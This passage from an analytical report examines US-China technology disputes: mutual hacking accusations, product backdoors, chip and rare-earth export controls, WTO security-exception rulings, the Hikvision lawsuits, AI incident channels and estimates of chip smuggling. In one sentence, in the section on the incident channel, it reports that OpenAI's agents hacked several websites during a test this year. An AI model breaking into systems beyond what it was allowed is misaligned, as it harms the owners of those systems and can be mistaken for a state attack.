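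In August 2025 the foreign ministry also endorsed a Chinese industry association's report that the United States had attacked Chinese targets through computers in Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands (CGTN, *Spokesperson*, 2025). In March 2026 a journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools for automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids. Mao Ning, another ministry spokeswoman, replied briefly, and without giving evidence, that the United States had been "pre-positioning against China's critical infrastructure" even before AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

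Both governments have published some technical evidence. China's national computer emergency centre issued an analysis of the time-centre intrusion that gave dates, described dozens of tools and linked one to an NSA toolkit. But hackers leaked that toolkit in 2017, so others could have built on it. The American case against Volt Typhoon has more independent support. For the August 2026 case, the FBI, the NSA and a US military cyber unit issued a joint advisory, but even if a company has intelligence agencies as clients, they may not have ordered each break-in.

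It would still be a mistake to dismiss China's accusations as invented. The Snowden documents showed that the NSA hacked Huawei, and the agency could well be interested in the time centre too. The claim about purpose is weaker, because hackers who want to steal information may begin in exactly the same way as those who want to cause a blackout, and an investigator who finds them early cannot always tell which they intend.

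The same uncertainty applies to Volt Typhoon, though to a lesser extent. American agencies argued that its targets had little value for spying, which makes sabotage a more plausible purpose.

Chinese officials have also pointed to actual disruption. Wang said in May that "a certain country" had openly claimed this year to have damaged others' critical infrastructure by cyber means during regional conflicts. He almost certainly meant the United States. After American forces seized Venezuela's president in January, President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone off "due to a certain expertise that we have". He did not explain further. If the expertise was hacking, the operation is a better example of an attack on civilian infrastructure than anything either government has proved against the other.

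### Hidden functions in products

Documented cases of hidden functions reflect worse on the United States than on China. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged the machines to read customers' messages, as the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. More recently, the NSA tampered with exported network equipment.

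Evidence of deliberate hidden functions in Chinese products is thinner. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, but its sources did not name the makers or say how many inverters had them. In 2016, researchers found that software from Adups, a Shanghai company, was secretly sending users' text messages from some Android phones to a server in China. Adups said it had written the software for another client and that the software had ended up on American phones by mistake.

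These cases help to explain Beijing's worry about the H20. They also show why it matters who a rule applies to. The 2020 initiative called on companies not to install backdoors, but intelligence agencies owned Crypto AG. The UN norm is better in such cases because it puts the duty on governments.

The word "illegally" in the 2020 text creates another gap. A government could pass a law requiring a backdoor and then argue that data obtained through it was not obtained illegally. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. It doesn't mention backdoors, but a foreign buyer of Huawei equipment cannot rule out a secret order under it. American law also lets intelligence agencies secretly compel companies to hand over data.

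### Weaponised interdependence

The third demand, that governments should not cut others off, resembles an idea in *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They began by observing that global networks tend to grow unevenly. A bank joining a payment network wants to reach as many other banks as it can, so it joins the largest one, which makes that network larger still. Eventually most traffic passes through a few hubs.

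A government with legal power over a hub, and agencies able to use that power, can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell. The government can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian organisation whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data after the September 2001 attacks to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

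American chip controls closely fit the half of the argument about denying access. The hubs are Nvidia, the makers of chip-design software and a few equipment manufacturers, and Washington can give orders to most of them. It also reaches TSMC in Taiwan by claiming jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. Washington was able to use these hubs to cut China off once it wanted to, though it hadn't created them for that purpose.

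US chip controls are becoming more useful for surveillance. Under the November 2026 rules, BIS can learn from suppliers which companies use large foreign data centres and who owns them, and the Chip Security Act could allow it to find out where individual chips are. This is much less intrusive than reading the data on the chips, but it would still give the US government a fairly detailed map of the world's AI computing, which no other government has.

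### China's rare-earth licences

China has a comparable hub in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and other components. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, soon after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring a licence for each export of seven of these metals and of magnets containing them. The rule covered every destination, so European and Japanese manufacturers had to apply too.

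In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which added five elements and, for the first time, claimed authority over some goods that foreign companies made abroad. A foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Exports for making the most advanced chips would have been reviewed case by case. The claim over foreign-made goods closely resembles the method Washington had used against Huawei, and was probably copied from it.

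China suspended the October rules the following month as part of the trade truce. By early December 2026 its main mineral controls stood like this:

| Chinese measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban of December 2024 | Exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences and may not supply the US military |
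| Licences of April 2025 | Samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, to any country | In force |
| Expansion of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some foreign-made goods, and related technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's commerce ministry announced on 9 November that it would extend its suspension of the October rare earth rules until January, in a short statement that gave no other details (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). Two weeks later, it extended the suspension of its 2024 ban on critical mineral exports. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said this second step suspended restrictions on the United States and was "not an elimination of China's export-control regime" (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical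 minerals*, 2026).

The licences still in force have the same two effects as the American controls. China can deny supply by refusing an application or delaying a decision. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said the two sides were still working to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels" (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The supply problems evidently outlasted the suspension of the October rules.

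Beijing also learns from the licences who buys what. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Chinese officials were asking foreign applicants for production details and confidential customer lists. A Japanese magnet maker that answered fully would be giving its customers' names to a government whose own magnet industry could approach them.

Rare earths fit Farrell and Newman's theory less neatly than chips or payments do. A refinery is a big supplier rather than a hub that other people's messages pass through, and being able to withhold a metal that few others refine is ordinary market power. China gets the surveillance effect mainly by asking questions on its forms. BIS learns about foreign data centres the same way, so the difference doesn't make one government's controls more of a weapon than the other's.

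The two sets of controls differ more in purpose. Washington mainly wants to hold back China's most advanced computing for years, whatever Beijing does in return. Beijing has mostly restricted mineral exports in response to American measures, and has relaxed its controls when it got a deal. However, Washington also traded away its controls on chip-design software, and Beijing has kept its ban on sales to the American military during the truce.

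China was enforcing the April licence requirements on metal exports when it told the UN in July 2026 that supply chains should stay open. It could reply that a licence requirement isn't a ban and that it controls these metals because they have military uses. The United States makes the same two arguments about chips, so if they justify China's controls, they also justify much of what China complains about.

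### The state security minister's warning

On 13 September 2026, eleven days before Xi was due at the White House, the head of the Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an article in the CAC's journal on the dangers of AI. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named two American models with strong hacking abilities, Claude Mythos from Anthropic and GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He said some countries and organisations could now find software flaws quickly and in bulk, and link them into complete attacks that threatened China's critical infrastructure.

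Chen's argument was about what the models could do, and he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. The Chinese case against the H20 was also about capability, but Chen's is better supported because Anthropic and OpenAI have publicised what their models can do. Western governments share the worry. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months.

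Chen's first warning, though, was that "hostile forces" were using AI to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" against China, as The Standard reports. This stretches the idea of weaponisation beyond power grids and chips to cover speech. A rule against weaponisation in this sense might prohibit foreign governments from running fake accounts, which Washington also dislikes, but Beijing could also use it to condemn a newspaper article about Xi. The United States is very unlikely to accept a rule that broad.

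He also wrote that China must control its own core technologies, including chips. He did not mention China's own offensive operations, though the Justice Department had linked his ministry, China's civilian intelligence agency, to the hacking company three weeks earlier. Martin adds that leaked documents appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Recorded Future News, which employs Martin and reported the leak, belongs to a security company whose products Beijing reportedly told Chinese firms in January to stop using. The outlet therefore has a reason to dislike Beijing, but that is not much reason to doubt the documents.

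Since then China has rejected similar warnings about itself. In November, British cybersecurity officials forecast that China and Russia would regularly use AI in cyber operations within two years. Mao Ning called the forecast a smear meant to hold back Chinese AI, according to Omni's *Peking slår tillbaka mot brittisk cybervarning*. The British report, like Chen's article, warned about what a rival might do with AI, but Beijing accepts such warnings only when the rival is the United States.

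### Human control and the incident channel

The two governments have agreed on AI where neither has to give up a capability. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, lead the dialogue. Their next session was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

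The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, much as OpenAI's agents hacked several websites this year. Beijing might mistake the break-in for a government attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that it is unclear how either side would convince the other that it wasn't one. A quick call from someone the Chinese trusted, followed by the company's logs, would help.

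The public statements do not define an "incident" or name the officials who would answer the line. An investor quoted in the newspaper asked whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash. Calls may also go unanswered. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The 2015 deal between Obama and Xi also included a cybercrime hotline, but the two governments were accusing each other of hacking a decade later.

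Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency occurs. This seems right, since officials who speak every month are more likely to believe each other in an emergency. In the September talks, the Americans also hoped to curb AI-directed cyberattacks and the Chinese hoped to reopen the question of chip controls, according to press reports that Stan (2026), in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, could not confirm.

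After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said that the two presidents had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

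If Bessent's account is accurate, both leaders accept that their armed forces will use AI and are discussing only who gives the orders. This largely undermines the fourth demand. The United States has had a Cyber Command since 2010, China set up a separate Cyberspace Force in 2024, and neither country shows any sign of disbanding its force.

### Which version could bind both?

The rule against attacking civilian infrastructure has the best chance of succeeding. Both governments have already accepted a voluntary version, and each would suffer badly if the other ignored it. A blackout or a poisoned water supply is also hard to hide, although the attacker may be hard to identify.

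The rule would be of little use unless it covered pre-positioning, which is what each side accuses the other of. It would also need a shorter list of protected targets than China's. Hospitals, water systems and civilian nuclear plants would be a sensible start. Arms factories would have to come off China's list, because no military would promise to spare them in a war. Power grids are a harder case because they supply military bases as well as homes.

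An agreement not to weaponise cyberspace would be hard to verify. Neither government will let the other search its intelligence agencies' computers, and each could keep calling intrusions into its own networks sabotage and its own intrusions abroad intelligence-gathering. Intelligence agencies would lose very little by promising to stay out of certain hospitals' and water systems' networks entirely, and such a promise would avoid some of this argument because any intrusion would break it, whatever the purpose.

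A rule against hidden functions could in principle bind both governments, and their 2015 norm is already a step toward one. Each government would have to promise not to order or plant such functions in civilian products, instead of asking companies to refrain. But even a careful inspection can miss a well-hidden circuit, and intelligence agencies have gained too much from tampering for either government to trust the other's promise alone. The rule might still be useful after a violation is discovered.

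Beijing's position on supply describes American conduct more than it proposes a rule for China. A ban on cutting off dependent countries would end American chip controls, but it would also end China's April 2025 licences, which are its best means of resisting those controls. Neither government has offered to give up its own controls. They might agree on something smaller, such as advance notice of new controls or exemptions for medical equipment. The demand for no military use of AI or networks is even less likely to be met, since neither government applies it to its own forces.

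## When national security justifies a trade restriction

Beijing defends its rare-earth licences as security measures and calls American chip controls an abuse. According to Global Times, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian said in June 2026 that Washington had repeatedly abused export controls "under the pretext of national security". American officials make similar accusations about Chinese measures. When China restricted purchases from Micron in 2023, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, called it economic coercion.

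The United States and China both accept that national security can justify a trade restriction, but they disagree about particular cases. It is often unclear whether anyone else has the authority to judge them.

### The exception in the trade rules

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 is now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which the United States and China both belong. It forbids most bans and quotas on imports and exports, but Article XXI makes an exception for security. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato et al., 2025) reprints the article with long extracts from the first ruling on it.

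Under the main part of the exception, a government may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action fits one of three descriptions:

- it relates to nuclear materials
- it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", directly or indirectly
- the government takes it during a war "or other emergency in international relations"

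The article also lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests, so it can use the exception without revealing its intelligence.

If the words "which it considers" cover the whole provision, a government can declare an emergency and nobody may contradict it. The American delegate who explained the draft in 1947 wanted a narrower exception. He said that an exception for any measure relating to security interests "would permit anything under the sun", and that countries should not be able to use it to protect their industries whenever they liked. His example of an emergency was the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it already tightly controlled its exports and imports.

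### How the 2019 panel limited self-judgment

No WTO panel interpreted the exception until April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel had to stop reviewing the case as soon as Russia invoked the exception.

The panel disagreed, reasoning that the three descriptions exist to limit a government's discretion and would be pointless if the government could also decide whether they applied. Whether a war or emergency exists is a matter of fact, so a panel can check that and whether the government acted while it lasted. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Political and economic quarrels count only if they also raise military or public-order concerns.

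The panel left most other questions to the government. A government can choose its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them clearly enough for a panel to see that they are genuine. It can also decide what is necessary to protect those interests, as long as the measure could plausibly protect them. The panel found that Russia had met these conditions and ruled in its favor.

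The plausibility condition is easy to meet, but governments sometimes fail it. In 2020 another panel considered Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster after the Saudis had cut off relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could keep the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible connection between the security interest and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate service that was showing the broadcaster's programmes.

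The United States took part in the Russian case as a third party and sided with Russia on the main legal question. It called security issues "political matters not susceptible for review", according to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. It later conceded that the panel had jurisdiction, but maintained that there were no legal criteria for judging a country's view of its own security. China told the panel that it could review Russia's claim but should use "extreme caution", and also referred to a country's "sole discretion" over its own security interests. China evidently wanted to be able to challenge other countries' security claims without having its own examined too closely.

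### The ruling on American metal tariffs

In 2018 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that cheap imports were weakening industries the country needed for its defence. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) suggested that the United States might pass the new test, because "heightened tension or crisis" could describe its situation. It acknowledged that this might be a minority view.

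On 9 December 2022, a WTO panel ruled on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had cited worldwide overcapacity in metals as an emergency. The panel held that an emergency had to involve serious or critical international tension, and that overcapacity did not qualify.

Later that month, a panel also ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. The panel accepted that relations had worsened over Beijing's treatment of the city, but found that they had not worsened enough to amount to an emergency. This ruling is more relevant to chips than the earlier one because it concerned a real political conflict between the United States and China.

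Washington rejected both rulings and appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments. An appeal therefore leaves a panel's report without legal force indefinitely.

### China's complaint about the chip controls

China filed DS615, its complaint about American chip controls, three days after the metals ruling. Its commerce ministry called the filing a necessary way to defend China's "legitimate interests", according to *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

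The US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the provisions that China says the controls breach. The most important is Article XI of the GATT, which forbids restrictions on exports, including those imposed through licences. Others require a country to treat all WTO members alike, publish its trade rules promptly and apply them reasonably. China also cited the WTO agreements on investment, patents and services.

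The case seems to have hardly moved. USTR still listed it as pending in January 2026, and the latest documents were USTR's February 2023 replies to Russia and Taiwan, which had asked to join the consultations. Consultations are the first stage of a WTO dispute, and China could have asked for a panel after 60 days. In its reply to Taiwan, USTR repeated that national security issues are not open to WTO review. China may see little point in continuing, since Washington could appeal any defeat to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals. If a panel interpreted the security exception narrowly, the ruling could also be used against China's rare-earth licences.

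If a panel heard the case, the United States would probably lose on Article XI and have to rely on the security exception. It would have trouble showing an emergency under the Hong Kong ruling, especially while the two presidents are holding friendly summits. The clause on supplying a military establishment is more promising. The United States could argue that chips sold to Chinese companies indirectly supply the Chinese military, but a panel would have to decide how indirect the supply can be. It might accept the argument for a company with military contracts and reject it for one that makes video games.

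### What domestic law requires

Each government's own laws affect companies more directly than the WTO does.

| Test | What it asks | Are the reasons public? | Can a court review the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Export Control Reform Act | Would the item significantly help another country's military, or would controlling it serve American foreign policy? | Usually for rules, but licence decisions are confidential | Only to a very limited extent |
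| FCC's "unacceptable risk" | Has Congress or a qualified agency found such a risk? | Usually in brief, though the evidence may be secret | Yes, but judges defer on security |
| Chinese cybersecurity review | Could the product endanger critical infrastructure, data or supply? | The regulator need not publish them | The review rules provide no appeal |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the government to use export controls only as far as necessary, and only after considering their effect on the American economy. But it also treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as part of national security, and states that American companies must compete in world markets to keep that leadership. The Act can therefore be cited both by officials seeking to block a sale that would help a Chinese rival and by Nvidia in arguing for that sale.

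The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts normally review agency decisions. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it cannot challenge a restriction only on the grounds that BIS misjudged the risk. A restriction may also not be public at first. Investors learned of the April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip from a company filing.

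A Chinese cybersecurity review is broader still. Reviewers consider the risks of sabotage, supply interruptions, and data being stolen or sent abroad, as well as the supplier's compliance with Chinese law and any other factor that might endanger infrastructure or data security. Companies can generally sue government agencies under Chinese law, but not over acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. No company is known to have challenged a cybersecurity review in court. Micron, for example, had no published findings to dispute after its review.

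The American tests can also lead to tighter and looser restrictions at the same time. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, noted in June that the FCC was tightening its restrictions while the Commerce Department had loosened export controls and reportedly put off adding more Chinese companies to the Entity List. These policies may be consistent, since a camera in an American power station and a chip in Shenzhen pose different risks. But the contrast makes it harder to believe that either agency is just following the evidence about China.

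### Hikvision in court

Two lawsuits by Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, show how far a court can limit an American security ban. In the first, Hikvision and its competitor Dahua challenged the FCC's November 2022 ban, arguing that their cameras were not communications equipment and so should never have been on the agency's Covered List.

In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Pan, 2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress had settled the companies' listing in the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, because it knew they were on the list when it ordered the FCC to ban listed equipment. The court therefore did not decide whether the FCC had been right to list them, and it did not examine whether their cameras were dangerous. It added that judges should defer to the government on security.

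The companies did win on the scope of the ban, which applied to cameras used to guard "critical infrastructure". The FCC had defined that term as anything connected to 16 sectors of the economy or 55 national functions. Hikvision and Dahua said this could include coffee shops, used-car lots and dry cleaners. At the hearing, the FCC's lawyer could not name any infrastructure that the definition left out. The court struck down the definition as arbitrary and told the FCC to write another.

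This did not get Hikvision's new cameras into American shops. The company went back to the court, asking it to make the FCC process its applications (Communications Daily, *Hikvision Asks D.C. Circuit to Order FCC Action on Device Certification Requests*, 2025). The judges refused in February 2025 (Shepardson, *US court rejects Hikvision bid to lift FCC ban on equipment approvals*, 2025).

The second lawsuit concerns cameras that the FCC had already approved. In October 2025 the FCC created a procedure for restricting existing approvals, and Hikvision sued that December. The company argues that Congress never let the FCC withdraw approved equipment on security grounds (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*). The FCC replied in April, in its *Brief for Respondents* (2026), that the court had already rejected this kind of argument and that Hikvision had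 no right to sue yet, because the procedure did not itself restrict any of the company's products.

Two months later, the FCC banned imports of Hikvision's older models for security-related uses. In its notice, the FCC (2026) supported the ban by pointing out that the government had publicly identified the equipment as an unacceptable risk "for years". But how long the equipment has been on the list is not evidence that it is dangerous. The judges nevertheless seemed unpersuaded by Hikvision at the hearing on 6 October, according to *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* (Dreid, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

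Courts can at least insist that a judge sees the government's reasons. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* describes an August 2026 appeals court ruling on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes the drone maker DJI. A lower court had upheld the Pentagon's claim that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, although the Pentagon had blacked out everything but the heading of its explanation and the judge had not read the secret version. The appeals court sent the case back so that the judge could read it, but DJI stays on the list in the meantime.

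### Is computing power a military good?

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. Supporters of a broad reading of national security argue that computing power is dual-use to an unusual degree. The same H200 chip can train a shopping assistant or help to design a missile, and nobody outside the data centre can easily tell which it is doing, so a buyer could easily break a promise of civilian use undetected. The Congressional Research Service also points to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to put commercial technology to military use. On this view, the government has to restrict sales to the whole country because it can't reliably separate safe buyers from dangerous ones.

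Critics reply that this reasoning has no limit, since armies also need steel, electricity, lorries and boots. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic footwear industry in case of an emergency. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that world trade could fall into "a black hole in which the exceptions will become the rules".

Advanced chips are a better candidate for restriction than shoes because a large number of them could significantly improve a country's weapons or codebreaking, and very few companies can make them. A government could limit the dual-use argument by requiring both conditions and considering whether a narrower restriction would be enough. It could then control the H200 without restricting ordinary laptop processors.

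However, American officials have sometimes set a much broader goal. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Almost any improvement in China's computing industry would reduce that lead, even if it had no military use. The dual-use argument can justify controls on particular products, but not a general policy of keeping China behind.

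### A university, a router and a fee

A ban is easiest to justify when the buyer of an accelerator is a military university. If Northwestern Polytechnical University used H200s for weapons research, the sale would fall under the GATT's clause on supplying a military establishment, or come very close to it. The sale would also meet the American test. A few chips would add little to China's military power on their own, but BIS can reasonably consider the effect of allowing all such sales. This ban doesn't depend on the argument that computing power in general is military. That argument matters when the buyer is Tencent, where the case for a ban is considerably weaker.

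The FCC's ban on foreign household routers meets the American test much more easily than the international one. It is valid under US law because the required agencies found an unacceptable risk. At the WTO, the United States would have to show an emergency. It could cite Volt Typhoon as preparation for an armed conflict, which might just be enough. If so, a ban on routers from companies under Beijing's control would be plausible protection, but a ban on every foreign router would be harder to defend. The dual-use argument doesn't help much either, because hackers can hijack almost any device with an internet connection.

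The terms for exemptions make the router ban look even more like protection for industry. According to Mondaq's *The FCC's Covered List*, an exemption formally depends on a finding that the device does not pose an unacceptable risk. But applicants must also submit a plan for American production, which has no bearing on whether the device poses such a risk.

Washington allows China to buy some chips in return for a fee, such as the 25% charge on the H200. Since the fee doesn't make the chips any safer, critics may conclude that Washington invented the security risk or never took it seriously.

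A government can charge a fee on chip exports to China even if the chips pose a real security risk, just as it can tax cigarettes even though they cause cancer. Officials might think that selling a chip carries some risk but also has benefits, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They could then allow limited sales to vetted buyers and take a share of the money. They might also have changed their minds as Chinese chips improved. A fee shows that the government considers the risk tolerable at that price.

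The cigarette comparison is limited, because a tobacco tax reduces smoking by raising the price, whereas a 25% charge on a $27,000 H200, or $6,750, is unlikely to deter Tencent. The fee therefore needs a justification other than security. Article XI of the GATT forbids export bans and quotas but not export taxes. But the GATT's duty to treat all members alike also covers export charges, so Washington would still have to explain why it collects this one only on sales to China.

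The stronger objection to the fee is that a government that earns money from each approval has a reason to approve sales it would otherwise refuse. The limits on volume and the screening of users suggest that BIS did consider the security risk. But BIS keeps its individual licence decisions confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it would have allowed the same sales without payment.

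## What the restrictions have achieved

A restriction can be lawful and well justified and still not work. Whether it has worked depends on its aim, and the US and Chinese governments each have several aims.

| Aim | What would count as success | A figure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | China has less computing power than it would have had otherwise | Licences refused, which leave out smuggled and rented chips |
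| Slowing a rival's AI | The rival's models arrive later, or serve fewer users | One model's test scores |
| Keeping a commercial lead | American companies keep their customers and income | Sales in China alone |
| Building domestic industry | Domestic companies make more and better products than they otherwise would | A count of chips that ignores their speed |
| Making networks safer | Intrusions become rarer or less harmful | The amount of equipment removed |
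| Gaining leverage in talks | The other government gives something up to have the restriction lifted | A threat that changes nothing |

These aims often conflict. Selling H200s to Tencent earns Nvidia money and keeps Tencent's engineers on Nvidia's software, but it adds to China's computing power. When Beijing refused the same chips, it helped limit that computing power, as Washington intended, but also sent customers to Huawei. Leverage conflicts with denial almost by definition, because a government usually has to lift a restriction to get anything for it. Washington's negotiators succeeded in trading the controls on chip-design software for rare-earth magnets, but the trade defeated the aim of keeping that software from China.

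### China's computing power

China publishes no full count of its AI chips. Researchers estimate the total from sales and production figures, customs records, or how much AI people in China use.

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses sales and production data to estimate that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more than that, and China's share had been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a newer estimate, based largely on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

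Estimating the number of chips in China from the amount of AI use is much less certain. The central estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment, with a range of 10% to 30%. If the figure were 10%, the same amount of AI use would require twice as many chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on Chinese AI systems as a lower bound because they could include only verified systems.

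The ownership figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what those companies can use. But the gap is too wide to be explained by measurement error. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

A gap doesn't prove export controls caused it, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres. The orders Chinese companies placed when Washington relaxed the rules are better evidence. By January 2026 they had ordered more than two million H200s. Epoch's estimates imply that China's whole stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, was equivalent to about two million H100s. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the orders would have roughly doubled that stock. Some companies may have ordered more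 than they needed because they expected rationing, but it is hard to believe Chinese companies would have owned so little computing power in a free market.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. It estimates that computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, measured by peak arithmetic speed, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling supplied about a third of China's computing power at the median estimate and more than half at the top of the range.

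Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of these. One is the prosecution of Super Micro employees over $2.5 billion of servers, although the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China. The other is Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

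Epoch then had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Its median assumption is that investigators find a quarter of smuggled chips. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This guess affects the result more than any other input about diversion, and there is no good way to check it.

For the second calculation, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers that journalists had found inside China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then raised the result to allow for buyers that arranged their own imports. The first approach gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

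The two agree, which is reassuring, but some of the same chips probably appear in both. Two earlier estimates are also not fully independent. The Washington think tank CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, because customs agencies sometimes record the same goods under different countries or categories.

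Counts limited to chips named in documents give far smaller totals. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. These totals exclude contracts for an "AI server" that don't name the chip inside, so they are evidence that restricted chips were still arriving but not a measure of how many.

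C4ADS also examined Megaspeed's ownership and cited its $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports into South-East Asia, where Nvidia found most of the processors. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* wrongly presents the whole $4.6 billion as chips that moved to China.

By Epoch's central estimates, chip smuggling into China tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Epoch attributes part of the increase to the April 2025 restriction on the H20, which gave buyers another reason to turn to the black market. Increased smuggling therefore replaces some of the computing power China loses when a new control stops legal sales.

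How much smuggling matters also depends on the buyer. A company training a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, which a black market supplies slowly and at a high price, while a weapons laboratory may need a few dozen. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces a network of 374 companies using more than 3,800 procurement records from the Chinese military and government. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) kept acquiring A100s and H100s for years, although the controls caused friction and shortages. The controls have thus limited China's total computing power fairly well, but they have worked least well against the military buyers that Washington cites to justify them.

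### Huawei's output and what limits it

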